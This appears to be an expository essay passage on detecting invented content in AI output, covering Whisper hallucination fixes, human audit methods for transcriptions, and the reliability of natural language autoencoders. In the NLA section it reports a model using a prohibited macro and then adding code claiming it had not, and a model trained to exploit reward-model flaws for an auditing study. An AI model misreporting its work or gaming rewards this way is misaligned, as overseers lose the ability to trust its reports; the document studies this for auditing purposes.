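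In *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026) changed the activations in Whisper's encoder, which processes the sound before the decoder writes any text. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses a model's activations as a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. They trained a classifier to find the features that best predicted invented text. While Whisper ran, they shifted ten of these features in the direction associated with silence and converted the result back into activations.

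On their full test set, this steering reduced the hallucination rate of large-v3 from 86.9% to 27.3%. It also raised the word error rate on ordinary English speech, from 2.11% to 3.70% on clear recordings and from 4.02% to 7.58% on harder ones. Steering one layer instead of two reduced the hallucination rate almost as much, to 29.0%, with word error rates of only 2.38% and 4.87%.

Steering did far more damage in Mandarin, where the two-layer version raised the character error rate on one collection from 9.3% to 59.9%. Aparin and colleagues suspect that the autoencoder distorted Chinese speech because it had seen none in training. A company that tested the method only in English would miss this increase.

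Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala edited the decoder's activations instead. They compared noise clips that produced text with noise clips that did not, and removed the component that distinguished them. They recommend applying the edit only when Whisper's own probability of no speech is at least 5%. The table shows the effect of each method on large-v3.

| Method | Invented text on city noises | WER, clear speech | WER, harder speech |
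|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining three heads | 99.97% → 15.5% | 2.12% → 2.19% | 4.07% → 4.13% |
| Steering one encoder layer | 96.0% → 30.7% | 2.11% → 2.38% | 4.02% → 4.87% |
| Steering two encoder layers | 96.0% → 19.9% | 2.11% → 3.70% | 4.02% → 7.58% |
| Editing the decoder selectively | 76.1% → 2.7% | 4.06% → 6.17% | 5.87% → 6.57% |

The starting rates differ because the studies define invented text differently. Wang and colleagues counted any output, Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala counted text that remained after Whisper's own filter, and Aparin and colleagues counted clips that the filter's scores would have classified as speech. Aparin and colleagues' full test set included some sounds labelled as speech, so some of the remaining 27.3% may be legitimate.

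Retraining the three heads did the least harm to speech. Selective editing left the least invented text, but it made Whisper reject 2.9% of the clear speech recordings as silence. A separate speech detector did nearly as well in the same study. It left invented text on an average of 5.2% of clips, compared with 4.1% for selective editing, and rejected none of the speech recordings. But such detectors vary in accuracy, and Wang and colleagues cite one that was right on only 61% of clips in a collection of environmental sounds.

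All these methods reduce invented text by leaving blanks, some of which may be where there was real speech. Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala suggest keeping the uncertain segments and flagging them for a person or a second transcription. For medical or legal recordings, this seems clearly better than deletion, since a reviewer can play a flagged segment but won't know to look for a missing one.

### What developers' published rules ask for

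OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. In October 2026, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a version organised around five values, one of which is honesty and transparency. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that this value includes being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. In the prescription example, a model following this value would report that the first digit is unreadable, since a bare "10 mg" implies that the model read it.

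An earlier version of OpenAI's Model Spec already included "Express uncertainty" as a guideline, a default that other instructions can override (Mowshowitz, *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, considers the new version similar in practice. If developers can still override the default, a strict output format could suppress a warning without breaking the rules.

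CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* compares the Spec with Anthropic's constitution, the written principles that guide how Anthropic's models behave. It also reports that OpenAI acknowledges its current models do not yet fully reflect the updated Spec.

OpenAI's *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) measured how well six models complied with the version before the update, using 596 prompts that cover every section of the Spec, including honesty. GPT-4o complied in 72% of cases, GPT-5 Thinking in 89% and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking in 87%. GPT-5 Thinking, which scored highest, was also the grader, so it may have favored its own style of answer. Guo and Wolfe warn against taking the absolute scores too seriously, because they do not reflect how important each rule is or how often it applies.

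The prompts contain only text and mostly describe simple, everyday situations, so the test does not cover unreadable images. The missing-input tests described earlier are more relevant. In OpenAI's test, GPT-5.2 Thinking often failed to report that a chart was missing. But those tests do not cover a single unreadable digit on an otherwise legible page.

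## How a human auditor finds guesses that were not flagged

Even the model trained to tag its own errors left about one error in every 14 untagged words, so somebody has to check the unflagged text. The auditor has to start from the source, because good guesses read well and can't be found from the output alone.

| Step | What the auditor does | What can still slip through |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Confirm the input | Opens the file that the model received and checks that a person can read or hear it | Damage to a single word |
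| 2. Compare lengths | Compares the length of the output with what the source could hold | Substitutions, which barely change the length |
| 3. Read first | Transcribes a random sample of the source before seeing the AI's version | Errors outside the sample |
| 4. Compare models | Looks at every place where independent models differ | Errors that the models share |
| 5. Check names, numbers and dates | Compares each one with the source, even where the models agree | Errors in ordinary words |
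| 6. Plant test items | Puts clear but improbable words into test pages, and known errors into some outputs | Kinds of error that nobody planted |
| 7. Estimate what remains | Calculates a limit on the error rate from the sample | Rare errors that cluster on a few pages |

The order of the steps matters because an auditor who has already read the output cannot do step 3 properly. A program can do the counting in step 2 without showing her the text.

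### The input and the length of the output

The auditor should open the file as it reached the model, after any resizing or cropping. Source Library, a project that uses AI to transcribe and translate old books, sent Gemini Flash a reduced image of a Hebrew manuscript page. The model returned 122 characters of Mandaic, a different script. An auditor who opened only the full-size scan would have seen nothing wrong with the input.

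She should also ask whether this kind of input could contain the information in the output. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) point out in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* that a telephone consultation includes no physical examination. Yet two of the three commercial AI scribes they had audited recorded one in their notes of telephone consultations. She can catch that invention without playing the recording.

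Length is another quick check. Ten minutes of conversation contain perhaps 1,500 words, so a transcript with 4,000 or 300 needs an explanation. Source Library suggests rerunning any page whose transcription is more than three times as long as the collection's median. Software can also look for repetition. *LaCour!* (2023), a collection of hearings at the European Court of Human Rights, used automatic checks for repeated sentences and unusual characters in Whisper's transcripts. *Towards AI-Driven Policing* (2025) counted lines that appeared three or more times in transcripts of police body-camera footage. These checks find runaway output, but they miss substitutions of the same length, such as "10 mg" for "40 mg".

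### Why the auditor has to look first

An auditor who sees "10 mg" in the output before looking at the smudged digit will be inclined to see a 1. The clearest evidence for this effect comes from covert police recordings, which are often so hard to make out that courts give the jury a transcript to help them follow.

Fraser (2018), in *‘Assisting’ listeners to hear words that aren’t there*, had 76 people transcribe a minute of such a recording from a murder trial. She then asked one group to find the phrase "Adelaide bank account", which she had made up because a few syllables vaguely suggested it. She asked the other group to find "At the start we made a pact", a phrase from the police transcript that was crucial to the guilty verdict. Earlier research had shown that phrase to be inaccurate.

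Fraser and Kinoshita (2021), in *Injustice Arising from the Unnoticed Power of Priming*, ran a similar test on 50 students with four seconds of heavy breathing from an emergency call in New Zealand. A police officer had thought he heard "I shot the prick" in the breathing, but phonetics experts on both sides of the case agreed he was wrong.

| Suggested phrase | Wrote it before the suggestion | Heard it after the suggestion |
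|---|---|---|
| "Adelaide bank account" | 1 of 76 | 37 of 37 |
| "At the start we made a pact" | 0 of 76 | 11 of 39 |
| "I shot the prick" | 0 of 50 | About half |

The suggestion also affected how listeners transcribed other parts of the recording. In a section unrelated to the made-up phrase, 3% of Fraser's listeners wrote "bank" on their first try, compared with 37% of those who tried again after reading about the bank account.

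Students could be confident and still be misled by a suggestion. Nearly all those who accepted the false phrase as their first suggestion were confident that they heard it, and all but one of them changed their minds moments later when the researchers suggested "I can't breathe". The share of students who heard no words fell from 38% to 14% after the first suggestion. This is the most worrying result for an audit, because to find a guess an auditor often has to recognise that there is nothing to read.

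"Adelaide bank account" was probably more persuasive than the police phrase because it fitted the sounds better. An AI's guess usually fits both the context and the surviving evidence, so it may well be persuasive too.

The effect should be weaker where the speech is clear, but people still miss errors there. *Written evidence (POL0002)*, which Harrington submitted to a House of Lords committee, describes a University of York experiment in which people corrected transcripts made by speech recognition software. At one point the speaker said "But yeah, no" but the transcript had "Yeah I know", which turns a denial into an acknowledgement. Only 40% of participants corrected it.

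Priming changes what people perceive, and people may also defer to a machine when the evidence in front of them contradicts it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls this tendency automation bias. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced.

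Reviewers also miss many errors in AI-written text. In a study by Biro and colleagues, summarised by Fox and colleagues, reviewing physicians caught only about a quarter to a third of the planted errors. Clinicians surveyed in *Trusted but Not Fully Verified* said they verified 70% of AI-drafted content on average, and those who trusted the tools more tended to verify less.

Other evidence is more favorable to human review. *For the record*, a review of AI scribes, reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in speech recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four tested experts on tasks from their own work, whereas many of the nine used online workers with no stake in the answer. Expertise and a reason to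 care probably help, but the radiologists were also doing a task from their own profession, so an archive should not assume that its specialists are immune to automation bias.

An auditor can take the simple precaution of reaching their own answer before seeing the AI's. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites research in which this reduced over-reliance. Forensic transcribers already work this way. Harrington explains that they typically write several drafts before learning anything about the case. In one recording, police thought the speakers were discussing drug weights, but an independent transcriber found that they were talking about weights at the gym. Transcribing an indistinct recording this way takes 60 to 100 times its length, so an auditor has time to do it only for a sample.

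For a document, a program can pick random lines from the source and hide the AI's text. It has to pick them from the source because the output doesn't include lines that the model skipped. The auditor writes down what each line contains and marks anything she cannot read. The program reveals the AI's version only after she has done this.

If the auditor's transcription differs from the AI's, she looks at the image again. She collects the words that she marked as unreadable but the AI transcribed without a flag, because these may be guesses. The AI may still have read such a word correctly, perhaps with help from a clearer copy elsewhere on the page. To check whether the ink supports the AI's reading, she can show several colleagues the image and two plausible options, such as "10" and "40", without saying which is the AI's. If they split evenly, the ink does not favor either reading.

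### Humphries's cross-model check

Comparing models covers the whole text, not only a sample as reading first does. Mark Humphries tested this method on his English manuscripts and published the results on Generative History. He used Gemini 3 Pro's transcription as the baseline and had Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7 transcribe the same images. Wherever either differed from the baseline, he treated the text as a possible error and checked it against the image.

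Not counting errors in punctuation and capitalization, the baseline had 139 errors in 10,060 words. The comparison marked 374 places, about seven per page, and 106 of them were real errors. The table counts each marked place as one word.

| | Words | Errors | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another model disagreed | 374 | 106 | 28% |
| All three models agreed | 9,686 | 33 | 0.34% |
| Whole text | 10,060 | 139 | 1.4% |

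By checking the 374 marked words, about 4% of the text, a person could find 106 of the 139 errors (76%). Checking 374 words at random would have found about five. Almost three in four marks were false alarms, but each takes only a few seconds to check because the reviewer knows which word to look at. At five seconds each, all 374 would take about half an hour.

The comparison should only mark words and leave the correction to a person. Humphries used to give one model's transcription to another model to correct, which worked well with older models. With newer ones, the second model introduced about as many errors as it removed.

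His software displays the transcriptions next to the image, so the reviewer sees suggested readings before she has read the word. This probably had little effect on his count, since he had a verified text to compare with. In ordinary use, it would be safer to hide the readings until the reviewer has looked at the word.

### The errors that all three models shared

In 33 places, all three models wrote the same wrong text. If the models made errors independently, we would expect fewer than one shared error among the baseline's 139 errors, even if each of the other two models misread 5% of words, because both would misread the same word only 0.25% of the time.

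The shared errors included corrected spellings, such as "Moose" for "Mooss", and the page numbers and damaged words described earlier. The rest were five omissions, two small insertions and three misread dates or numbers. The models could usually copy historical spellings, so Humphries thinks the ones they corrected were especially improbable given the training data. Two of the models come from Google and one from Anthropic, but the training data for all three presumably contains "Moose" far more often than "Mooss".

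Errors also coincide because some words are hard to read, but the corrected spellings are what one would expect from models with similar priors. Comparing models detects a guess only when they guess differently. They did so for the unreadable region of the Uruguayan microfilm because many different words could have filled the gap. For the unreadable digit on the prescription, all three models would probably write "10", since they would all have learned that it is the usual dose. The comparison would then not mark the digit, however many models the auditor added.

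The choice of models therefore matters more than their number. The reader of Humphries's blog who transcribes Polish handwriting compares two Gemini models, and *Towards AI-Driven Policing* compared two sizes of Whisper. Such pairs probably make more of the same mistakes than models from different companies do, so their agreement is weaker evidence that a transcription is correct.

### Why repeated runs of one model are weak evidence

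Running the same model several times is easier than finding a second one, but it only shows whether the model's output is stable. Source Library tested this by having Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite transcribe three Hebrew pages three times each, with the temperature (which controls how randomly the model picks tokens) set to zero. All three runs of each page were identical. The table compares the length of these transcriptions with the length of those by Gemini 3 Flash.

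| Page | Flash, characters | Flash Lite, characters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Asis rimonim* | 640 | 2,859 | 4.5 |
| *Sefer ha-bahir* | 621 | 4,735 | 7.6 |
| Key of Solomon | 587 | 15,957 | 27.2 |

On the Key of Solomon page, Flash transcribed instructions for a silver amulet. Flash Lite began with instructions for a ring, then repeated a sentence about a great secret until it had written almost 16,000 characters. Source Library concludes that Flash Lite's text had nothing to do with the page. Source Library had no proofread text to check against, and Flash gave three different readings of the page in three runs, so its transcription is a doubtful standard for judging Flash Lite's. But no single manuscript page of this kind holds 16,000 characters, so Flash Lite must have invented most of its output.

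At temperature zero, the software always takes the most probable token, so three identical runs provide little more evidence than one. When Source Library raised the temperature to 0.3, no two of Flash Lite's three runs on a Hebrew page agreed. A little randomness can therefore expose an unstable invention, but it will often miss a guess backed by a strong prior. A model that gives "10" a probability of 95% will write it in all three runs 86% of the time (0.95³), even if every run samples from its full probabilities.

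Inconsistency can also make a good transcription look unreliable. Flash rarely produced identical transcriptions of Sanskrit pages, but its runs matched in 98% of their characters and differed only in a few ambiguous signs. An auditor who relied on consistency would have preferred Flash Lite's Hebrew transcriptions to Flash's Sanskrit ones.

A vote between models could also have gone wrong. The larger Gemini 3.1 Pro produced the same kind of runaway text as Flash Lite on both Hebrew manuscripts. Its output there matched Flash Lite's in 45% of characters and Flash's in only 10%, so a rule that picked the two most similar outputs would have chosen the two that contained invented text.

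Source Library found that turning on "thinking", in which the model writes out reasoning before it answers, stopped Pro's repetition on the Key of Solomon page and cut its output from 10,117 characters to 1,009, which it calls a cure. Pro's new text described a clay vessel, a copper seal and a lead amulet, while Flash's described a disc of pure silver. Both texts are a reasonable length and suit a book of magic, but at least one must be largely wrong. Only someone who reads Hebrew manuscripts can tell whether Pro's new text is a transcription of the page.

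### Names, numbers and dates

Three of the errors that all of Humphries's models shared were dates or numbers, so an auditor should check dates and numbers against the source even where the models agree. If there are too many to check, she can start with those where an error would do the most harm.

An auditor will not find unflagged guesses by checking whether a transcript makes sense. In *Automatic transcription in policing contexts*, Harrington, Wormald and Buckley tested a speech recogniser based on Whisper on interviews with 13 young men from Bradford and Leicester. Its error rate was 10.3%, and about 60% of the errors were wrong words. Of those wrong words, 32.4% changed the meaning but made sense in context, or roughly 20 in every 1,000 words transcribed. Most of these sounded similar to the word the speaker had used. The researchers expect errors that sound right and make sense to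 be the hardest to spot.

An outside list can help an auditor find wrongly guessed names. *LaCour!* checked that the judges' names in each transcript matched the list of those attending. This check would catch a judge who was absent, but it would miss a remark attributed to the wrong judge if that judge had attended.

The auditor should list the names, numbers and dates in the source and then look for each one in the output. If she works only from the output, she will not notice what is missing. Fox and colleagues found the same weakness in LLM judges, which read a transcript and a note and report problems. They gave eight judge designs pairs of notes, with a single error planted in one note of each pair, and measured how often the judge gave the flawed note the lower score. Random guessing would do this 50% of the time. The judges did it for 79–94% of added or altered facts but only 50–63%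 of omissions.

Results improved when the judge first listed the facts in the transcript and then checked each one against the note. One version of this method flagged 24.6% of the notes with omissions and 2.7% of the complete ones, and another flagged 36.9% and 6.2%. Such a judge can help find omissions, but it misses too many to replace a person's list. It is also poor at finding inventions, since the version with fewer false alarms flagged only 3 of 20 notes with added or altered facts.

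### Planting test items

To measure silent correction, the auditor needs perfectly clear words to which the model assigns a low probability. Real documents contain too few of these, so she has to plant them, as Lee and colleagues did in their altered documents.

The auditor starts with pages typical of the collection and changes some words to improbable ones, such as "Moose" to "Mooss" or a common surname to a rare one with a similar spelling. For print, she can typeset the altered page in a similar font and scan it on the usual equipment. For handwriting, she can build the new word from letters elsewhere on the page. A colleague who has not seen the original then reads each altered word. She discards any the colleague cannot read, because an error on an unclear word would not show that the prior overrode clear evidence.

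The model then transcribes both versions of each page. The invented results below are for 200 altered words.

| Result | Unaltered version | Altered version |
|---|---|---|
| Copied exactly | 198 | 183 |
| Replaced with the original word | – | 12 |
| Misread in another way | 2 | 5 |

The silent correction rate is 12 out of 200, or 6%, and applies only to clear, improbable words. If one in 50 words in the collection is of this kind, the model silently corrects about 1.2 words per 1,000. The unaltered pages show that ordinary misreading cannot explain the 12 replacements.

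The same method works for the prescription. A test page with a clearly written "40 mg" shows whether the model overrides a legible dose, and one with the first digit covered shows whether it guesses the missing digit without flagging it. The auditor should keep these pages out of the archive, where someone might mistake them for real records.

The auditor also needs to check planted items. When Fox and colleagues tried to remove every trace of a fact from a clinical note, 44% of their attempts failed verification, mostly because the fact remained elsewhere or the note no longer read naturally. Similarly, if the auditor changes a surname in one line but not in the next, the page still contains evidence for the original spelling.

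Famous texts make poor test items unless the auditor alters them. *Gamechanger* (Minturn, 2026) describes a University of Virginia event where library staff tried AI transcription on their collections. The librarian Dimitri Kastritsis watched ChatGPT correctly transcribe the first chapter of the Koran, and wondered how much of the output came from the page and how much from training. Source Library cites Pro's transcription of a passage from the Passover Haggadah as proof that the model reads printed Hebrew, but that passage is also widely known. Changing one word of either text would make it a demanding test, because the prior for the original word is so strong.

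Planting errors in the output tests the reviewers instead of the model. The auditor changes some correct words to plausible wrong ones, gives the text to reviewers as part of their normal work, counts how many of the errors they catch, and then restores the correct words. In *Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, clinicians who had seen AI tools make errors tended to check more thoroughly, so showing reviewers the errors they missed may also improve their checking.

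### Estimating what remains

Suppose the auditor checks n randomly chosen items and finds no errors. If the true error rate is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that remains reasonably compatible with it, she sets this probability to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

She can then say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 3/n.

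| Items checked without an error | Error rate is below |
|---|---|
| 50 | 6% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 1,080 | 0.28% |
| 10,060 | 0.03%, or 1 in 3,350 |

The third row is the earlier dose example, in which a check was worthwhile when the chance of error exceeded 1 in 360. To show that the error rate among unflagged doses is below that, the auditor would have to check about 1,080 of them and find no errors. The 3 in the formula becomes 4.7 if she finds one error and 6.3 if she finds two.

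The last row is the size of Humphries's sample, which supports a limit of one invention in 3,350 words, not his one in 10,000. Even that limit assumes that inventions are spread evenly through the text, and they probably cluster on difficult pages. An auditor therefore learns more about a collection from 300 words on 300 different pages than from 300 words on one page.

The rule also assumes that the auditor catches every error in the sample. If she catches only a share d of them, the limit rises to 3/(n × d). Suppose she notices only 40% of errors, like the participants who heard "But yeah, no", and finds none when she checks 1,000 words against a recording. The limit is then 0.75% instead of 0.3%.

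Planted errors can be used to estimate d, the share of errors that reviewers catch. If reviewers catch 9 of 30 planted errors, d is about 30%. If they also find 12 real errors, the text probably contained about 40 (12 ÷ 0.3), so about 28 remain. This estimate assumes that real errors are as easy to notice as planted ones. If they are harder to notice, more than 28 remain.

A researcher who needs a total can sometimes correct it without finding every error. Molloy (2026), in *Conducting Reliable Keyword Estimation with Unreliable ASR in Police Audio Data*, did this for police radio in Baltimore and Chicago, where speech recognition systematically got important terms wrong. The method uses a small sample labelled by people to correct the bias in keyword counts from the automatic transcripts. This improved the statistical validity of the estimates even when the transcripts were poor.

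To get a labelled sample of the 1,000 prescriptions with an unreadable first digit, the researcher would have to phone the prescribers of, say, 100 chosen at random, because rereading the pages would not reveal the dose. If five of the 100 prescriptions were for 40 mg, the researcher would estimate that 50 of the 1,000 patients were on that dose, whereas the AI's transcriptions show none. With a sample this small, the true number could plausibly be anywhere from about 16 to 113, and the researcher would still not know which of the other 900 patients were on 40 mg.

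## Invented detail in explanations of a model's internal activations

An activation is the list of numbers that a language model computes for a token at one layer. Some tools use a second language model, a verbalizer, to describe an activation in words. The verbalizer has its own prior, so it can add details that the activation does not contain. An auditor can't read the activation to check for these details, as she could read a page to check a transcription.

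These descriptions can support serious accusations. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the training of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. The task prohibited macros, but the model used one and then added a line of code stating that it had not. The verbalizer described the model as trying to mislead a grader, although the model had not written anything about a grader.

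### How a natural language autoencoder works

The tool in that example is a natural language autoencoder (NLA), which Anthropic introduced in May 2026. Its two parts both start as copies of the target, the model under study. The verbalizer receives a fixed prompt with the activation in place of one token, and writes a few short paragraphs about the activation. The reconstructor predicts the activation from those paragraphs alone.

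Training begins with a warm start, because an untrained verbalizer writes nonsense when given an activation. Claude Opus 4.5 reads snippets of text and guesses what a language model might be "thinking about" at the end of each one. The verbalizer learns to produce these guesses from the activations, and the reconstructor learns to do the reverse.

Reinforcement learning follows. The reconstructor turns each description back into numbers, and the closer these are to the original activation, the higher the verbalizer's reward. The reconstructor trains on the same descriptions, and a penalty keeps the verbalizer close to its warm start. The usual score is the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

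FVE = 1 − (reconstruction error ÷ error from always guessing the average activation)

A perfect reconstruction scores 1. Anthropic's NLAs typically scored 0.3 to 0.4 after the warm start and 0.6 to 0.8 at the end of training.

The score does not depend on whether the description is true. If a text is about a Korean dynasty and the verbalizer names the wrong king from that dynasty, the name still helps the reconstructor because it points to the right dynasty.

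### False details in Anthropic's tests

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measured false claims about the text the target was reading, since they could check those. They ran the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 on ordinary text and had a smaller model split the descriptions into claims and judge each one. About 64% of claims about themes were right, compared with 28% of claims about named people or things and 24% of claims about other details. In one case the verbalizer correctly identified Korean historical records but named a source the text did not mention. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a shorter account for general readers, shows a description of a two-line poem about a carrot that included the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the prompt.

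The researchers advise reading descriptions for their themes, giving more weight to claims that recur at several tokens, and confirming important findings by another method. They took this approach when an early version of Opus 4.6 answered an English prompt in Russian. The NLA's descriptions mentioned Russian well before the reply began and hardly mentioned other foreign languages. From these the team formed a hypothesis, which they confirmed by finding training examples with prompts translated into English and responses left in the original language.

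These accuracy figures cover only claims about the text. Auditors mostly want to know what the model believed or planned, and nobody has a comparable figure for claims about beliefs or plans.

### Descriptions based on the verbalizer's own knowledge

In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2026, first circulated in 2025), Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues studied two earlier kinds of verbalizer that answer questions about an activation: LIT, which requires training, and Patchscopes, which does not. They first tested whether standard evaluations of these tools require the activation. In a typical item, the target reads about a country and the verbalizer has to name its currency. With Llama 3.1 as both target and verbalizer, LIT averaged 64%, and so did the same model when it just read the text. With Ministral, reading the text did better than LIT, at 68% against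 61%. A high score on such a test therefore does not show that the verbalizer learned anything from the activation beyond what the text said.

The researchers then trained target models on biographies of invented people, which the verbalizer had never seen. The table compares how often LIT and a model without the activation correctly named a person's country.

| Facts in the biographies | LIT, with the activation | Model without the activation |
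|---|---|---|
| Typical for the person's name | 72% | 36% |
| Shuffled between people | 3% | 2% |
| Entirely made up | 0% | 0% |

The target model had learned the facts in the last row, but LIT reported none of them. LIT did well only where a person's name was a good clue to the answer. This resembles guessing the unreadable digit on the prescription.

Li and colleagues also reversed the experiment by training the verbalizer, but not the target, on the made-up facts. A faithful verbalizer should have scored zero, but LIT scored between 12% and 45% on the six kinds of fact. Lucky guesses may account for part of this if there were few possible answers, but the verbalizer had also been trained on those answers.

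The result may not fully apply to NLAs, because an NLA's verbalizer receives no question. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues argue that this makes an unprompted mention of Russian stronger evidence than a "yes" to "Does the model think the user is Russian?" But the verbalizer starts as a copy of the target model and has the same knowledge, so its guesses will often be right and hard to recognise as guesses.

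For one of its best results, Anthropic trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit supposed flaws in reward models, as documented in a fictitious Oxford study. According to Anthropic, AI auditors that had an NLA but no access to the training data discovered this motive in 12–15% of attempts, compared with less than 3% for auditors without an NLA. Some of the NLA's descriptions named the Oxford study. But the verbalizer had started as a copy of the altered model, so it could have recalled the study from its own weights. Such a description would still help an auditor find out what the model had learned, but it would not show that the model was representing the study when, for example, it put chocolate in a recipe.

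*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026), a follow-up that shares an author with the NLA paper, partly answers Li and colleagues' first criticism. Bazzani and Mossing looked for questions that the target model could not answer well from the text. They asked Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to guess a writer's age group, native language or historical period. For almost every wording of the question, it was more accurate when it read NLA descriptions of its own activations than when it read the text. However, Claude Opus 4.8 did much better from the text alone, so some models can get this information without the descriptions.

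Results were worse on questions about causes. In one test, the task was to tell whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer, and neither longer training nor a better NLA improved the results after the early stages. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may contain little information about what a model would have done in other circumstances.

### What a good reconstruction establishes

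*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment that tested how far the accuracy of a reconstruction can diverge from the truth of the explanation. The experimenters trained NLAs on Qwen2.5-7B using Anthropic's code and a fifth of its documents. For one NLA, they had Claude write implausible guesses for the warm start.

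| Warm start | Final FVE | Plausible statements after the warm start | Plausible statements at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude's best guesses | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| Implausible guesses | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

The second NLA reconstructed activations almost as well as the first, although 99.3% of its statements were implausible. In another run, the experimenters added to every guess a sentence saying that Carthage must be destroyed. Reinforcement learning removed it within 100 steps. Training can therefore remove useless text, but it keeps false text that helps the reconstructor.

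A few true words may have been enough to raise the FVE. Claude usually quoted the last word of the snippet correctly even when it made up everything else, and an NLA whose warm start described only the end of the text reached an FVE of 0.67. The experiment used one small model, and even its normal NLA was far less accurate than Anthropic's NLA for Opus 4.6. The Opus NLA nevertheless had a lower FVE, 0.61, which is another reason not to treat FVE as a measure of truth.

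Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested what the score shows about a single claim. He took descriptions from a released NLA, had another model change one claim in each, and checked whether the reconstructor came closer to the activation when given the original or the altered description. In one description, changing only "trademark" to "copyright" made a true statement about the conversation false.

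The original description won all 320 comparisons against descriptions of other activations. It won only 60.2% of comparisons against versions with one false claim, with a 95% interval of 47% to 73%, so it may have done no better than chance on these.

The geometry explains why. Denamganaï treats activations as directions and measures the angles between them. The reconstruction already missed the true activation by about 22 degrees. Changing one word moved it by about 1.6 degrees, almost at right angles to the existing error. For small angles, Pythagoras' theorem gives the approximate new error:

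√(22² + 1.6²) ≈ 22.06 degrees

The false word therefore adds about 0.06 degrees, which matches what he measured. A light paraphrase that kept every claim true added 1.78 degrees, about 30 times as much. These results come from one NLA, very small edits and claims about the text, so they don't show how well the score would work on claims about a model's intentions.

Deleting a claim is a slightly better test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that deleting true claims damaged the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to use for judging individual claims. A false claim that names the wrong king of the right dynasty can still help the reconstruction, and a true claim can be redundant if another sentence conveys the same information.

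A good score thus shows that the whole description contains enough information to reproduce much of the activation, as *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) also argues. Particular claims in the description may still be false, so an auditor should not use the score as its confidence in any one of them.

### Attempts to reduce invention

Lek and colleagues propose changing the score. The standard reconstructor has to give a single answer, and its best answer depends only on the average of the activations that fit the description. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point up, down, left or right. The description "It points left or right" rules out half the possibilities, but the verbalizer gets no reward for it because left and right average to zero, just as all four directions do.

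The alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation and rewards descriptions that help it remove the noise. Knowing that the activation points either left or right is now useful, because the reconstructor can rule out "up" when the noisy copy lies between up and right. The table shows the share of claims that the source text contradicted or did not support.

| Target model | Anthropic's released NLA | Lek and colleagues' rerun of the standard method | Flow-NLA |
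|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.6% | 83.7% | 71.9% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 83.1% | 77.8% | 60.8% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | Not tested | 81.3% | 72.8% |

Flow-NLA made fewer unsupported claims on all three models, but a clear majority of its claims were still unsupported. The measure may be too strict, since a correct claim about what the model expected to come next could count as unsupported if the text did not state it. But many errors were plain inventions. When a text gave a performer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, one standard NLA produced the names "Kristopher Ellis", "Scott Gellell" and "Tracy Ellzell".

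The descriptions were still useful. For every NLA in the table, a judge that read only the description picked the text's true continuation from ten options at least 95% of the time. With the standard method, unsupported claims and writing defects increased as reconstruction improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found a roughly constant rate of false claims in Claude models, so the increase may depend on the target model or the training setup.

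*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) presents AVPO, a method that reconstructs the source text from the activation, then has a different model answer questions using only that reconstruction. An auditor can inspect the reconstruction to see where an answer came from. On 250 one-sentence clinical summaries, three verbalizers that answer questions directly invented a patient's name in 87–99% of cases. AVPO did so in 10%, but it gave the correct name in only 3%.

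The other answers show why a no-evidence baseline is necessary. AVPO got the patient's sex right 70% of the time, but the answering model also scored 70% with no text.

Bazzani and Mossing tried rewarding accuracy directly. A judge model compared each description with the text and with several likely continuations, and rewarded specific, correct claims. When they applied this reward throughout training, false claims decreased, but the descriptions became vague. For a notice about a Korean language event with Cornell gift cards as a prize, the ordinary NLA invented links to Berkeley and Loyola, while the NLA trained with the reward throughout wrote "likely university setting". Adding the reward only for a short final phase improved accuracy and lost much less detail.

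However, the judge ignored claims it could not check, including claims about the model's inner state. Training could therefore remove errors about the text without making claims about the model's intentions more reliable. It could also make those claims harder to assess, because auditors would see fewer obvious errors, such as an invented university, that show the verbalizer is guessing.

### What a flag could rest on

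Until a better method exists, a specific claim about a model's beliefs or plans should have the status "inferred from context" by default. Three kinds of evidence could justify more confidence.

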